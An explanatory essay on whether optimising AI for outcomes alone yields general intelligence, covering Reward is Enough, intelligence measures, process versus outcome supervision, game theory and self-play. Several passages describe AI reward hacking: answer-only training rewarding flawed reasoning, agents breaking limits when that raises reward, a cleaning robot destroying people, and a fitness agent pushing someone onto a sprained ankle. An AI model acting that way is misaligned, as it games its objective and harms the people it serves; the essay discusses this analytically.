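# Whether optimising AI for outcomes alone produces general intelligence, and what game theory shows about it

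## What does it mean to optimise for outcomes alone, and what would count as general intelligence?

Outcome-only optimisation trains an AI system with a reward that depends only on the final result, such as winning a game or getting a sum right. Some researchers argue that an agent trained hard enough in this way, especially against other agents that are also improving, will have to learn to perceive, remember, plan and anticipate its opponents, and that these abilities will eventually amount to general intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and Precup, 2021) defends a broad version of this idea. Others reply that such training produces a system that excels only at a narrow task, or that it brings out abilities the system had already learned elsewhere, for instance from human text. The two sides disagree partly about what "outcome", "general" and "intelligence" mean, so the definitions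 come first.

### Agents, environments and reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. An agent is whatever chooses the actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on, and it responds to each action with an observation (what the agent gets to see) and a reward (a number that marks how good the situation is). *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates these terms with a coin game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) is to guess "one" every time, which is right in half the rounds. If the coins are biased,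 an agent that keeps count can discover this from the results alone and change its guess.

The agent aims for a large cumulative reward, which is the sum of its rewards over the whole run. The length of the run can change which agent does better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the quick agent has 900 and the explorer has 936.

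The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which it holds. The hypothesis is about how to express goals, not whether pursuing reward would make an agent intelligent. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) questions whether it would, arguing that intelligence involves weighing several conflicting objectives, which a single number may serve badly.

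### One maths problem, taught three ways

One problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is seven less than three times its numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14, and x = 14. A language model (a system that produces text piece by piece) can learn to solve problems like this in quite different ways.

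Under outcome-only optimisation a program looks at the last line and pays 1 for "14" and 0 for anything else. With language models this usually goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify the answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

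$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the model's policy, s_t is the problem together with the text so far, a_t is the next piece of text, r is the reward for adding it, H is the length of the response, and 𝔼 is the average over the responses the model might give. When only the outcome is rewarded, every r before the last is zero, so the sum equals the reward for the answer.

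Now suppose a model expands the bracket wrongly, writes 5x = 6x + 14, and then drops a minus sign on the final line. The two errors cancel, the answer is 14, and the model gets full marks. *AudioRSI* (2026) raises the same problem in training models to reason about sound, where a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful analysis.

Process supervision also scores the steps, so the bad bracket would lower the score. These step scores are expensive to collect. Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

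Imitation involves no score. The trainer gives the model a finished solution and adjusts the model until it predicts each next word well. Ordinary pretraining of a language model does the same with an enormous body of text. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) classes the copying of worked solutions as process-based, since the text contains the steps. It helps to separate copying from scoring here, because a model that copies gets its method from a person, and much of the dispute is over whether outcome training can find methods that no person supplied.

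On grade-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained on final answers was wrong about as often as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but its reasoning was flawed more often. Among problems with a correct answer, human checkers found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. These figures are noisy. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both checkers must agree that a step is bad, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one objection is enough. The answer-trained model does worse under every count, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

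Lightman and colleagues also found a difference in the answers. They trained graders to pick the best of many candidate solutions and left the solver unchanged. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the grader trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on answers. The two graders had learned from different data, which makes the comparison less clear, but a smaller experiment on identical data also favoured step-level training.

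The methods overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that learned from about 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome, yet could identify faulty steps, scoring 77.7 out of 100 on a test of that ability. A plausible reason is that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so the answer carries information about the steps. Designers can also combine the signals. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) uses logic puzzles in which the steps receive a weight of λ and the answer receives 1 − λ. With λ at zero, training made the models worse at abductive problems (reasoning back from observations to an explanation) than they had been before it began, and setting λ to 0.2 fixed this.

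"Outcome-only" describes the reward in one stage of training, and a system may have been through other stages first. The answer-trained model of Uesato and colleagues began as a large language model already trained on human writing, and its prompt included five worked examples. A program that begins with random moves and learns a board game by self-play, meaning against copies or earlier versions of itself, starts with neither, so the two systems' successes show different things about outcome-only training.

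### Two measures of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter boil down dozens of informal definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn that phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent that does well only in those still misses part of the total.

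On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is extremely narrow. It has a very high V in chess and a low V in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation, picks the action with the best record 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. The crude learner would lose every game of chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of other environments.

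Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K in general. The value also depends on the reference machine, which is effectively the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine shifts K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". It is more practical to shrink E. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula still works as a measure over a smaller set of environments. One could sum over a family of games, for example, but a high score would then show generality only across that family.

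Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring performance in the first place. Developers can buy performance, he argues, either by building in knowledge of the task or by piling on practice. His example is a program that stores every situation it has met and, faced with a new one, looks up the nearest match. Given unlimited data it could master any video game, and it would have learned next to nothing about handling novelty. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, his formula comes to an average, over some range of tasks, of

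$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts learning the task, and experience is the relevant new information it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have scored perfectly during practice. If that simplest behaviour also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs.

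By this standard, Deep Blue is narrow because its builders programmed its knowledge of chess into it. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2, is narrow too, because its skill came from practice, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The definitions differ on how to judge an agent that has practised ten thousand games for the equivalent of centuries and now plays them all well. Legg and Hutter would credit the performance, however much practice it took. Chollet would test how quickly the agent learns a new game. He also rejects any universal scale of intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised, and measures generality against the range of tasks people can learn. He places intelligence in the process that produces a skill, so he regards a trained network whose weights are fixed as only a product of that process,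 though a network that learns new tasks while it runs would presumably count as a learner. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it.

General intelligence here means the ability to reach many different goals in many different settings, including unfamiliar ones, which is common to both definitions.

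### When the environment contains other agents

For any one agent, a rival is part of the environment, but a part that is harder to deal with because it may be adapting too. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Its decision-makers are players, a player's complete plan of action is a strategy, and what a player gets at the end is a payoff. For example, suppose two fishing fleets share a bay and have agreed on a quota. In each cell below, the first number is fleet A's payoff and the second is fleet B's.

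| | B keeps the quota | B breaks the quota |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the quota** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the quota** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B keeps the quota, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Breaking the quota is therefore A's best response either way, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. When both break the quota, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes that pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in this game, and it gives each fleet 1 when both would get 3 by keeping the quota, so an equilibrium need not be good for either player.

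This is a general-sum game, meaning the payoffs in a cell can add up to any number, so the fleets have something to gain together. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Replacing each of B's payoffs with the negative of A's would make the table zero-sum. Both fleets would still break the quota, but there would be no joint loss, because the payoffs in every cell would add up to zero.

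Fishing goes on year after year, so it is a repeated game, in which a strategy can depend on what happened before. A fleet might keep to the quota until the other fleet breaks it, then break it every season afterwards. Against such a fleet, cheating gains 2 this year and loses 2 every year after, so it is a net loss if enough years remain.

Strategic competence is skill at choosing actions whose value depends on what others do, within a given game or family of games. It can be narrow, since a fishing fleet could have a great deal of it and be unable to do anything except fish.

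### How strong is the claim?

"Optimising for outcomes produces general intelligence" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no help to another.

The possibility claim, the weakest, holds that in some environment, maximising reward requires general intelligence. On Legg and Hutter's definition, this is true almost by construction. In an environment that first draws some μ from E with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and then runs it, an agent's expected reward is exactly Υ(π), so the agent that earns the most is by definition the most intelligent. (The probabilities add up to at most 1, and the agent gets no reward in any remaining cases.) Nobody could build this environment, because K is not computable. The ideal agent for it, which Hutter named AIXI, is not computable either.

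The practical claim is that learning methods people can build will reach general intelligence by maximising reward in a suitable environment. A proof about ideal agents is little help in judging this claim, because real training has finite data and computing power and can produce a narrow strategy that gets high reward. The evidence has to come from trained systems, and in particular from transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not part of the training.

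The inevitability claim, which is much stronger, is that any strong outcome-only optimisation among several agents ends in general intelligence, whatever the game. One clear counterexample would refute it. People who argue that competition "forces" intelligence to emerge often seem to mean this, but their evidence could at most support the practical claim.

### Keeping within limits

Whether a capable agent would respect constraints is a separate question from whether training makes it capable. A fishing fleet might keep to its quota or break it, however intelligent it is. Three kinds of constraint can each produce the same catch within the quota.

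The harbour authority could fit the boats with holds too small to carry more than the quota. This is an imposed constraint, which removes overfishing from the fleet's options and the bottom row from the table. Or the fleet might be free to overfish but hold back because the other fleet would retaliate for years. This is an incentive constraint, because keeping to the quota is the most profitable choice given what others will do. A fleet with an internalised constraint would keep to the quota even when overfishing was more profitable and nobody would ever know.

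Outcome-only optimisation affects each of these differently. It can teach an agent to work within an imposed constraint, or to find a gap the designers overlooked. It can teach an agent to obey an incentive constraint for as long as the incentive lasts. But when breaking a limit raises the reward, training works against an internalised constraint. One familiar result is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want.

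An observer cannot tell from one season of good behaviour which kind of constraint produced it. They would have to count the fish after giving the fleet a bigger hold, telling it that this is the last season, or sending the other fleet away.

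## Why would maximising one reward produce general intelligence?

The best-known case for the idea comes from David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, reinforcement learning researchers who worked at the AI company DeepMind. AI researchers have often given each ability its own objective, such as labelling photographs for perception or predicting words for language. Silver and colleagues propose that an agent pursuing a single reward in a complicated enough world would develop these abilities and many others together.

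### The argument

Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rich environment, such as the natural world, poses many kinds of problem, which call for many different abilities.
2. No agent can earn a high reward in such an environment without those abilities.
3. An agent that earns a high reward there therefore has them.

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is relief from hunger. To do well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels about where its stores are. The squirrel needs a good memory to avoid going hungry, even though it gets no separate reward for remembering.

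Silver and colleagues suspect that the choice of reward matters little. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might first learn to recognise pebbles and pick them up, but to collect more it would have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company.

Silver and colleagues argue that an agent in a rich environment cannot rely on instinct alone, because it has no room to store the right response to every situation it might face. It also has to learn from the life it is leading. An early human born in the Arctic would have needed to know about polar bears and ice, while one born in Africa would have needed to know about lions and mud. They explain general intelligence similarly, arguing that a long and varied life brings many new sub-goals, so even an agent with one overall goal needs the ability to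 achieve many.

Silver and colleagues' main example from AI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all together, found new openings and played safe when it was ahead. The same algorithm, applied separately to chess, learned a different set of skills. This is good evidence that a win-or-lose reward can produce many abilities within one game. Silver and colleagues accept that such games are far narrower than the environments animals live in, so the step from Go to the natural world is an extrapolation.

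The argument also covers rewards that arrive before the final outcome. The squirrel gets feedback from hunger throughout the day, whereas AlphaZero gets it only when the game ends. Silver and colleagues write that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way. Their account therefore gives little reason to expect an AI to learn successfully from, say, running a company for thirty years and receiving a single score at the end.

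### Other agents as part of the environment

Game theorists usually describe good play among several agents as an equilibrium. Silver and colleagues instead take one agent's point of view and treat the others as part of its environment. A rival that adapts to the agent's actions is then no different in principle from a jammed door that opens only after several pushes.

The best play can depend on how the opponent plays. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. A player who does this averages zero against any opponent, however badly they play. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging 0.25 points per round, so a reward-maximiser does better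 than the equilibrium player by exploiting the opponent's overuse of rock.

But the agent gains only while its opponent keeps the same weakness. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. Silver and colleagues recognise that an agent facing unknown or adaptive opponents may have to hedge or randomise, which in this game moves it back towards the equilibrium.

Another advantage they see in the single-agent view is that the highest achievable reward in a given environment is one number, while a general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. There is one such number if the other players' behaviour, including how they learn, is fixed in advance. If every player is a reward-maximiser, each one's environment depends on how all the others learn to behave, and telling them all to maximise reward does not determine a single outcome.

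### How much does the argument establish?

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the main question is whether premise 2 is true. It is most convincing for an agent that earns the highest possible reward. The best possible pebble collector would presumably own a company, but a fairly good one might walk along a beach with a bucket. A learning method that found this routine could easily get stuck on it, because a first attempt at quarrying brings in fewer pebbles than another day with the bucket.

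The argument therefore supports the possibility claim for the best possible agent. It supports a more realistic form of the claim than Legg and Hutter's formula does, because a squirrel has a small brain and lives in one wood. Silver and colleagues give examples that make it plausible that the natural world requires general intelligence, but they do not prove it.

The practical claim also requires training to find the behaviour that earns the high reward. Silver and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, with no guarantee of sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience). They expect the results to depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in biases, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for opening a safe with a 12-digit code, and a wrong code gives no clue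 to the right one, an agent that tries one code per second could need more than 30,000 years.

They do not make the inevitability claim, since everything in their argument depends on the environment being rich.

### Is the argument circular?

In *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Roitblat thinks the argument is so vague that it is almost meaningless. In the argument, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, reward measures whether they are achieved, and the pursuit of reward then explains intelligence. He compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

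General intelligence here means being able to reach many goals in many settings, and the claim is that pursuing one goal in one environment will produce it. This would be true by definition if "general intelligence" just meant "earning a lot of reward", but under the broader meaning it could be false. It is false for noughts and crosses, where a perfect player need not be able to do anything else. Silver and colleagues also set aside the trivial version of their claim, in which a designer picks a reward to produce a particular ability, for example by rewarding an agent for each object it identifies correctly.

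The argument becomes circular again if a rich environment is defined as one in which only a generally intelligent agent does well. Premise 2 is then true but yields no predictions about any actual environment. To avoid this, someone would have to define rich environments by features that can be checked before training starts. One candidate is the number of different situations relative to the size of the agent's memory. The example of the Arctic and Africa suggests this measure, but Silver and colleagues set no threshold.

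Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among things an agent already does. A mouse put in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, the legal moves, a method for searching sequences of moves, and itself as an opponent, so it never had to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns.

He is right that the designers supplied every legal move, but they did not supply strategies such as the new openings, which are sequences of those moves. Selection can build something new if it keeps small improvements and then varies them again. How far this can go depends on what the agent is able to vary. A program that can only output board moves cannot learn to do accounts, whatever the reward, while an agent that can write and run its own programs has far more behaviours to select from. Reward alone is not enough, and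 the range of possible behaviour matters as much as the richness of the environment.

### Kitchen robots, spiders and error-correcting codes

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises the examples. In one, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness learns to recognise utensils and to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. People would have to add rules from outside to prevent this.

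This objection is a good reason not to build the robot, but a robot that could carry out such a plan would be capable, so the objection is mostly about whether capable agents respect constraints. It does show that the reward would not explain everything a well-behaved robot does, because some of its behaviour would come from rules that people wrote.

Glukhov also argues that abilities involve trade-offs which a single reward cannot settle. A web-building spider has poor eyesight and a fine sense of touch. Better eyes might help it catch more food, but they would take energy to maintain, and he sees no common unit for comparing the two effects. The number of offspring is a plausible one, since extra food lets the spider lay more eggs and energy used on eyes leaves less for eggs. Similarly, a robot that drains its battery on an elaborate camera collects fewer pebbles, so a reward for collecting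 pebbles doesn't need a separate term for eyesight.

His most interesting objection concerns invention. Suppose an agent has to send messages over a noisy line. With a repetition code, it sends everything N times so that the receiver can correct errors. The chance of an error falls roughly as f^N, where f is about the chance of an error in one transmission, and the cost rises in proportion to N. The agent's reward then has the form

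$$R(N) = -\alpha f^N - \beta N$$

where α and β set how much errors and repetitions matter. An optimiser can find the best N. A block code does much better by adding a short summary to each block of data, from which the receiver can repair errors at little extra cost. Glukhov holds that block codes are a human invention and that no agent trained to maximise a single reward could recreate them.

Adjusting N will never produce a block code, because every value of N gives another repetition code. But an agent that searches over whole programs for encoding messages has block codes among its options. It might take far too long to find one, which would be a practical limit on the search that the formula doesn't cover.

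Finally, Glukhov points out that people honour commitments, such as marriages and struggling businesses, when the rewards seem to lie elsewhere, and keep rules they would gain by breaking. He concludes that reward cannot explain why rules exist. But reward can explain some rules, since the fishing fleets keep to their quota when cheating would bring years of retaliation. The other cases may mean that people don't maximise any single reward. If so, reward maximisation is a poor explanation of human intelligence, but a machine that did maximise reward might still become intelligent.

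### Which goals can a reward express?

A reward can train an agent to pursue a goal only if the reward captures that goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks can be expressed by Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the histories that policies lead to, and proved that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

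A version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a caretaker robot visits two rooms every evening and should leave the light on in exactly one of them, no matter which. The robot's state is just the room it is in, so a Markov reward for each room depends only on what the robot does there. Let the reward in room 1 be a₁ for leaving the light on and b₁ for turning it off, and let a₂ and b₂ be the corresponding rewards in room 2.

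| | Room 2 on | Room 2 off |
|---|---|---|
| **Room 1 on** | a₁ + a₂ (wrong) | a₁ + b₂ (right) |
| **Room 1 off** | b₁ + a₂ (right) | b₁ + b₂ (wrong) |

The rewards for the two right answers add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the rewards for the two wrong ones. The right answers therefore cannot both have higher rewards than both wrong ones, whatever the four numbers are. There is also no Markov reward that matches the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

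Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that, given a task and a finite environment, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance.

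The caretaker's problem disappears if the robot remembers what it did in the first room, because the reward in the second room can then depend on it. Outcome-only optimisation often works like this already. A program that marks a maths answer or scores a game can assess the whole answer or game, and a language model's situation includes all the text so far. The proof concerns rewards that ignore history, so it restricts outcome-only optimisation much less than it may seem to.

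*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* approaches the matter from preferences, and gives five conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to express them. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in a circle.
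- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

These four already guarantee a reward of a kind. They imply that each history has a utility (a number for how good it is), so one can pay the agent at every step by the amount its utility has risen. Working out that payment may require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for this. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Preferences meet all five conditions exactly when their utility u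 has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where h is a history, t·h is the same history with step t in front, and r(t) is the reward for that step.

*Scalar reward is not enough* objects that one number serves conflicting objectives badly. This objection sometimes amounts to rejecting continuity. For example, an agent might always put safety first and compare costs only between equally safe options. For this agent, no saving makes up for even a tiny extra risk, so the gamble that continuity requires does not exist, and a single number cannot represent the agent's preferences.

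The same critics argue that separate scores make an agent more adaptable. If fuel prices rise, a self-driving car trained on one blended score for time, comfort, safety and fuel has to learn again, while a car that has kept separate scores can weight fuel more heavily. This is a real advantage, but if prices change often and a car's single reward depends on the money it spends, the car would do better by tracking fuel and time separately anyway. The critics grant that an agent with a single reward could develop such internal scores, and that practical advantages of this sort do not refute the hypothesis.

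Silver and colleagues also have a more basic reply, which is that their argument needs only one goal that a reward can express. If they are right, a reward for collecting pebbles would be enough, and it is easy to write down.

### What must an agent with many goals know?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that handles a wide range of long tasks must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour could emerge without any internal representation of the world. He argued that the world is its own best model.

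"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that even a policy can implicitly contain one. Richens and colleagues define a world model precisely, as a set of approximate probabilities for what happens next after each action in each situation.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and follows a policy that depends on the goal it is given. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's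 chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The theorem is that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can work out each probability P in the environment with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P̂ is the estimate. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent on goals of depth 101. The estimate will be within about 7 percentage points of the truth, and at depth 1,001 it will be within about 2. An agent that does only 1% as well as the best reveals the probability to within 7 points if it can manage that at depth 8,001. Being even slightly competent at very long tasks takes accurate knowledge.

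In the proof, an observer asks the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch with some unknown probability. The observer asks it to pull the lever ten times and achieve either of two goals: the hatch opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The observer arranges the goals so that the robot's actions reveal which one it has chosen, then tries different values of r.

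If the hatch opens 70% of the time, the best choice at r = 6 is "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of being right. At r = 7 the best choice becomes "at most 7", with a 62% chance. The robot never has to state a probability, but its switch shows that the median number of openings is seven, which puts the hatch's probability of opening between roughly 65% and 74%. With 100 pulls, that range would be about one percentage point wide. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which widens the range.

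The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, meaning those that must achieve every goal with their very next action. If the robot has two levers, it only needs to know which is more likely to open the hatch. It will pull the same one whether the levers work 99% and 1% of the time or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this sort need not contain any useful information about the actual probabilities.

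They also tried a simpler version of the method on trained agents, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem's main limitation as support for the reward-is-enough argument is that it assumes breadth of goals. It shows what an agent must know if it can already carry out many different long instructions, but not that pursuing one reward would produce such an agent. AlphaZero, which is trained only to win, is outside its scope. Silver and colleagues would reply that one reward in a rich environment involves so many sub-goals that breadth will follow, but this restates premise 2, which the theorem does not support.

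The proof needs only a small set of simple either-or tasks, not every goal up to depth n, so training on a modest range of tasks might give an agent knowledge that is useful for many others. But that knowledge concerns one environment, and an agent could satisfy every assumption in a maze with twenty rooms. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a change of environment requires additional knowledge of what causes what. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses its model to plan. It covers only environments that the agent can see in full, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) presents an extension to agents with a partial view.

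The tasks in the proof involve a single agent navigating without rivals. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals could have acquired world models from simple tasks they had to get right the first time, without any special pressure from social life. Their suggestion challenges the view that competition is necessary for general intelligence, although a proof about what navigation requires doesn't show what happened in evolution.

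### Does evolution set a precedent?

Natural selection looks a lot like outcome-only optimisation, because it depends on how many descendants an organism leaves, by whatever means. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and it has produced general intelligence at least once. That is much better evidence than any board game provides that maximising one reward can produce general intelligence.

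Evolution is weaker evidence for the practical claim. Glukhov notes that plants make up the largest share of Earth's biomass, followed by bacteria, and that humans and other higher primates usually have only one or two young at a time. In his account, most genetic variation makes no difference to fitness, and evolution drifts into new ways of living without heading towards greater complexity. If he is right, the same kind of selection usually does not produce general intelligence. We also can't infer much about how likely general intelligence was to evolve from the fact that it evolved once, because only an intelligent species could ask the question.

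Evolution also took billions of years and involved a planet full of organisms. Engineers have far less time, but they can choose the environment and the learning method, and they do not have to start with single cells. Nobody knows how far these advantages make up for the difference in time and scale.

Silver and colleagues suggest that selection for fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from internal rewards explains how that brain develops into an adult's. Those rewards include hunger, thirst, pain and affection, and they can conflict. People also use contraception, which we would not expect if they were maximising reproductive success. Evolution therefore shows that selecting for one outcome can create intelligent agents that do not themselves pursue that outcome.

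### Learning from experience

Silver and colleagues doubted in 2021 that a fixed dataset would be enough for general intelligence. They wrote that a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts in the world can test its beliefs, find the gaps in its knowledge that matter most for its current problem and try things that nobody in the data has done.

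Silver and Sutton developed this into a programme in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. By then, language models trained on human writing had become the leading AI systems. Silver and Sutton argue that human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and science, because it does not contain discoveries people have yet to make. They therefore propose that agents learn mainly from their own interactions, over months or years instead of short conversations. Rewards would come from measured results in the world, not from a person's opinion of whether an action looks good. For someone who wants to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, sleep and step count.

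Measurements like these can improve without the person getting what they want. For example, an agent could raise the step count by urging someone to walk on a sprained ankle. Silver and Sutton propose using the user's feedback to adjust which measurements count. This would correct some mistakes, but it brings human judgement back into the reward.

According to slides from a McGill University course, based on the paper by Silver and colleagues, "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better slogan than "Reward is enough". In the slides, the natural world counts as a rich enough environment and some simulated worlds might, but most of the environments that reinforcement learning researchers use do not. Learning in the natural world raises a problem of speed. AlphaZero could play games against itself as fast as its computers allowed, but an agent that learns by helping someone get fit has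 to wait for the person to exercise.

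## Why would competition between agents raise ability, and where does the pressure stop?

Silver and colleagues' argument depends on a rich environment. An agent soon learns all it can from a simple one, and designing harder ones by hand is slow. Competition is attractive because each agent's task gets harder as its opponent learns.

### An opponent that keeps up

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine a version of Go with one player, who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes ordinary Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. The board is the same, so all the added difficulty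 comes from the opponent.

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another. When one player changes strategy, the other's best response changes too. Once the other player learns that response, the first faces a new problem, and the process repeats. Each player does whatever works best at the moment, and its opponent keeps changing what that is, so neither needs curiosity to keep learning. The pebble collector that had settled for gathering from one beach with a bucket would need a new method if a rival started clearing the beach first.

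A player also has to learn how to carry out a strategy. A goalkeeper who decides to run out and meet fast strikers has to judge their speed and time her run, so a change in the strikers' tactics trains her perception and movement too. Leibo and colleagues think innovation happens when a rival's new strategy pushes a learner out of a routine it would otherwise have kept.

Self-play also keeps the tasks at a suitable difficulty. In the Elo system, which rates chess players, the chance that player v beats player w is

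$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(f(v) - f(w))}}$$

where f is a player's rating and α sets the scale. A small rise in v's rating increases this chance in proportion to P(1 − P). That product is 0.25 between equals and about 0.01 when v already wins 99% of games, so the same improvement makes 25 times less difference to the results. A beginner who wins 1% of games has the same problem. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the success of self-play in games like chess partly by this effect, since an agent's own copy is always an even match.

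Self-play has a good record in board games. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, learned this way to compete with human experts. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, rediscovered several standard corner sequences that Go experts play, then dropped some for new variations.

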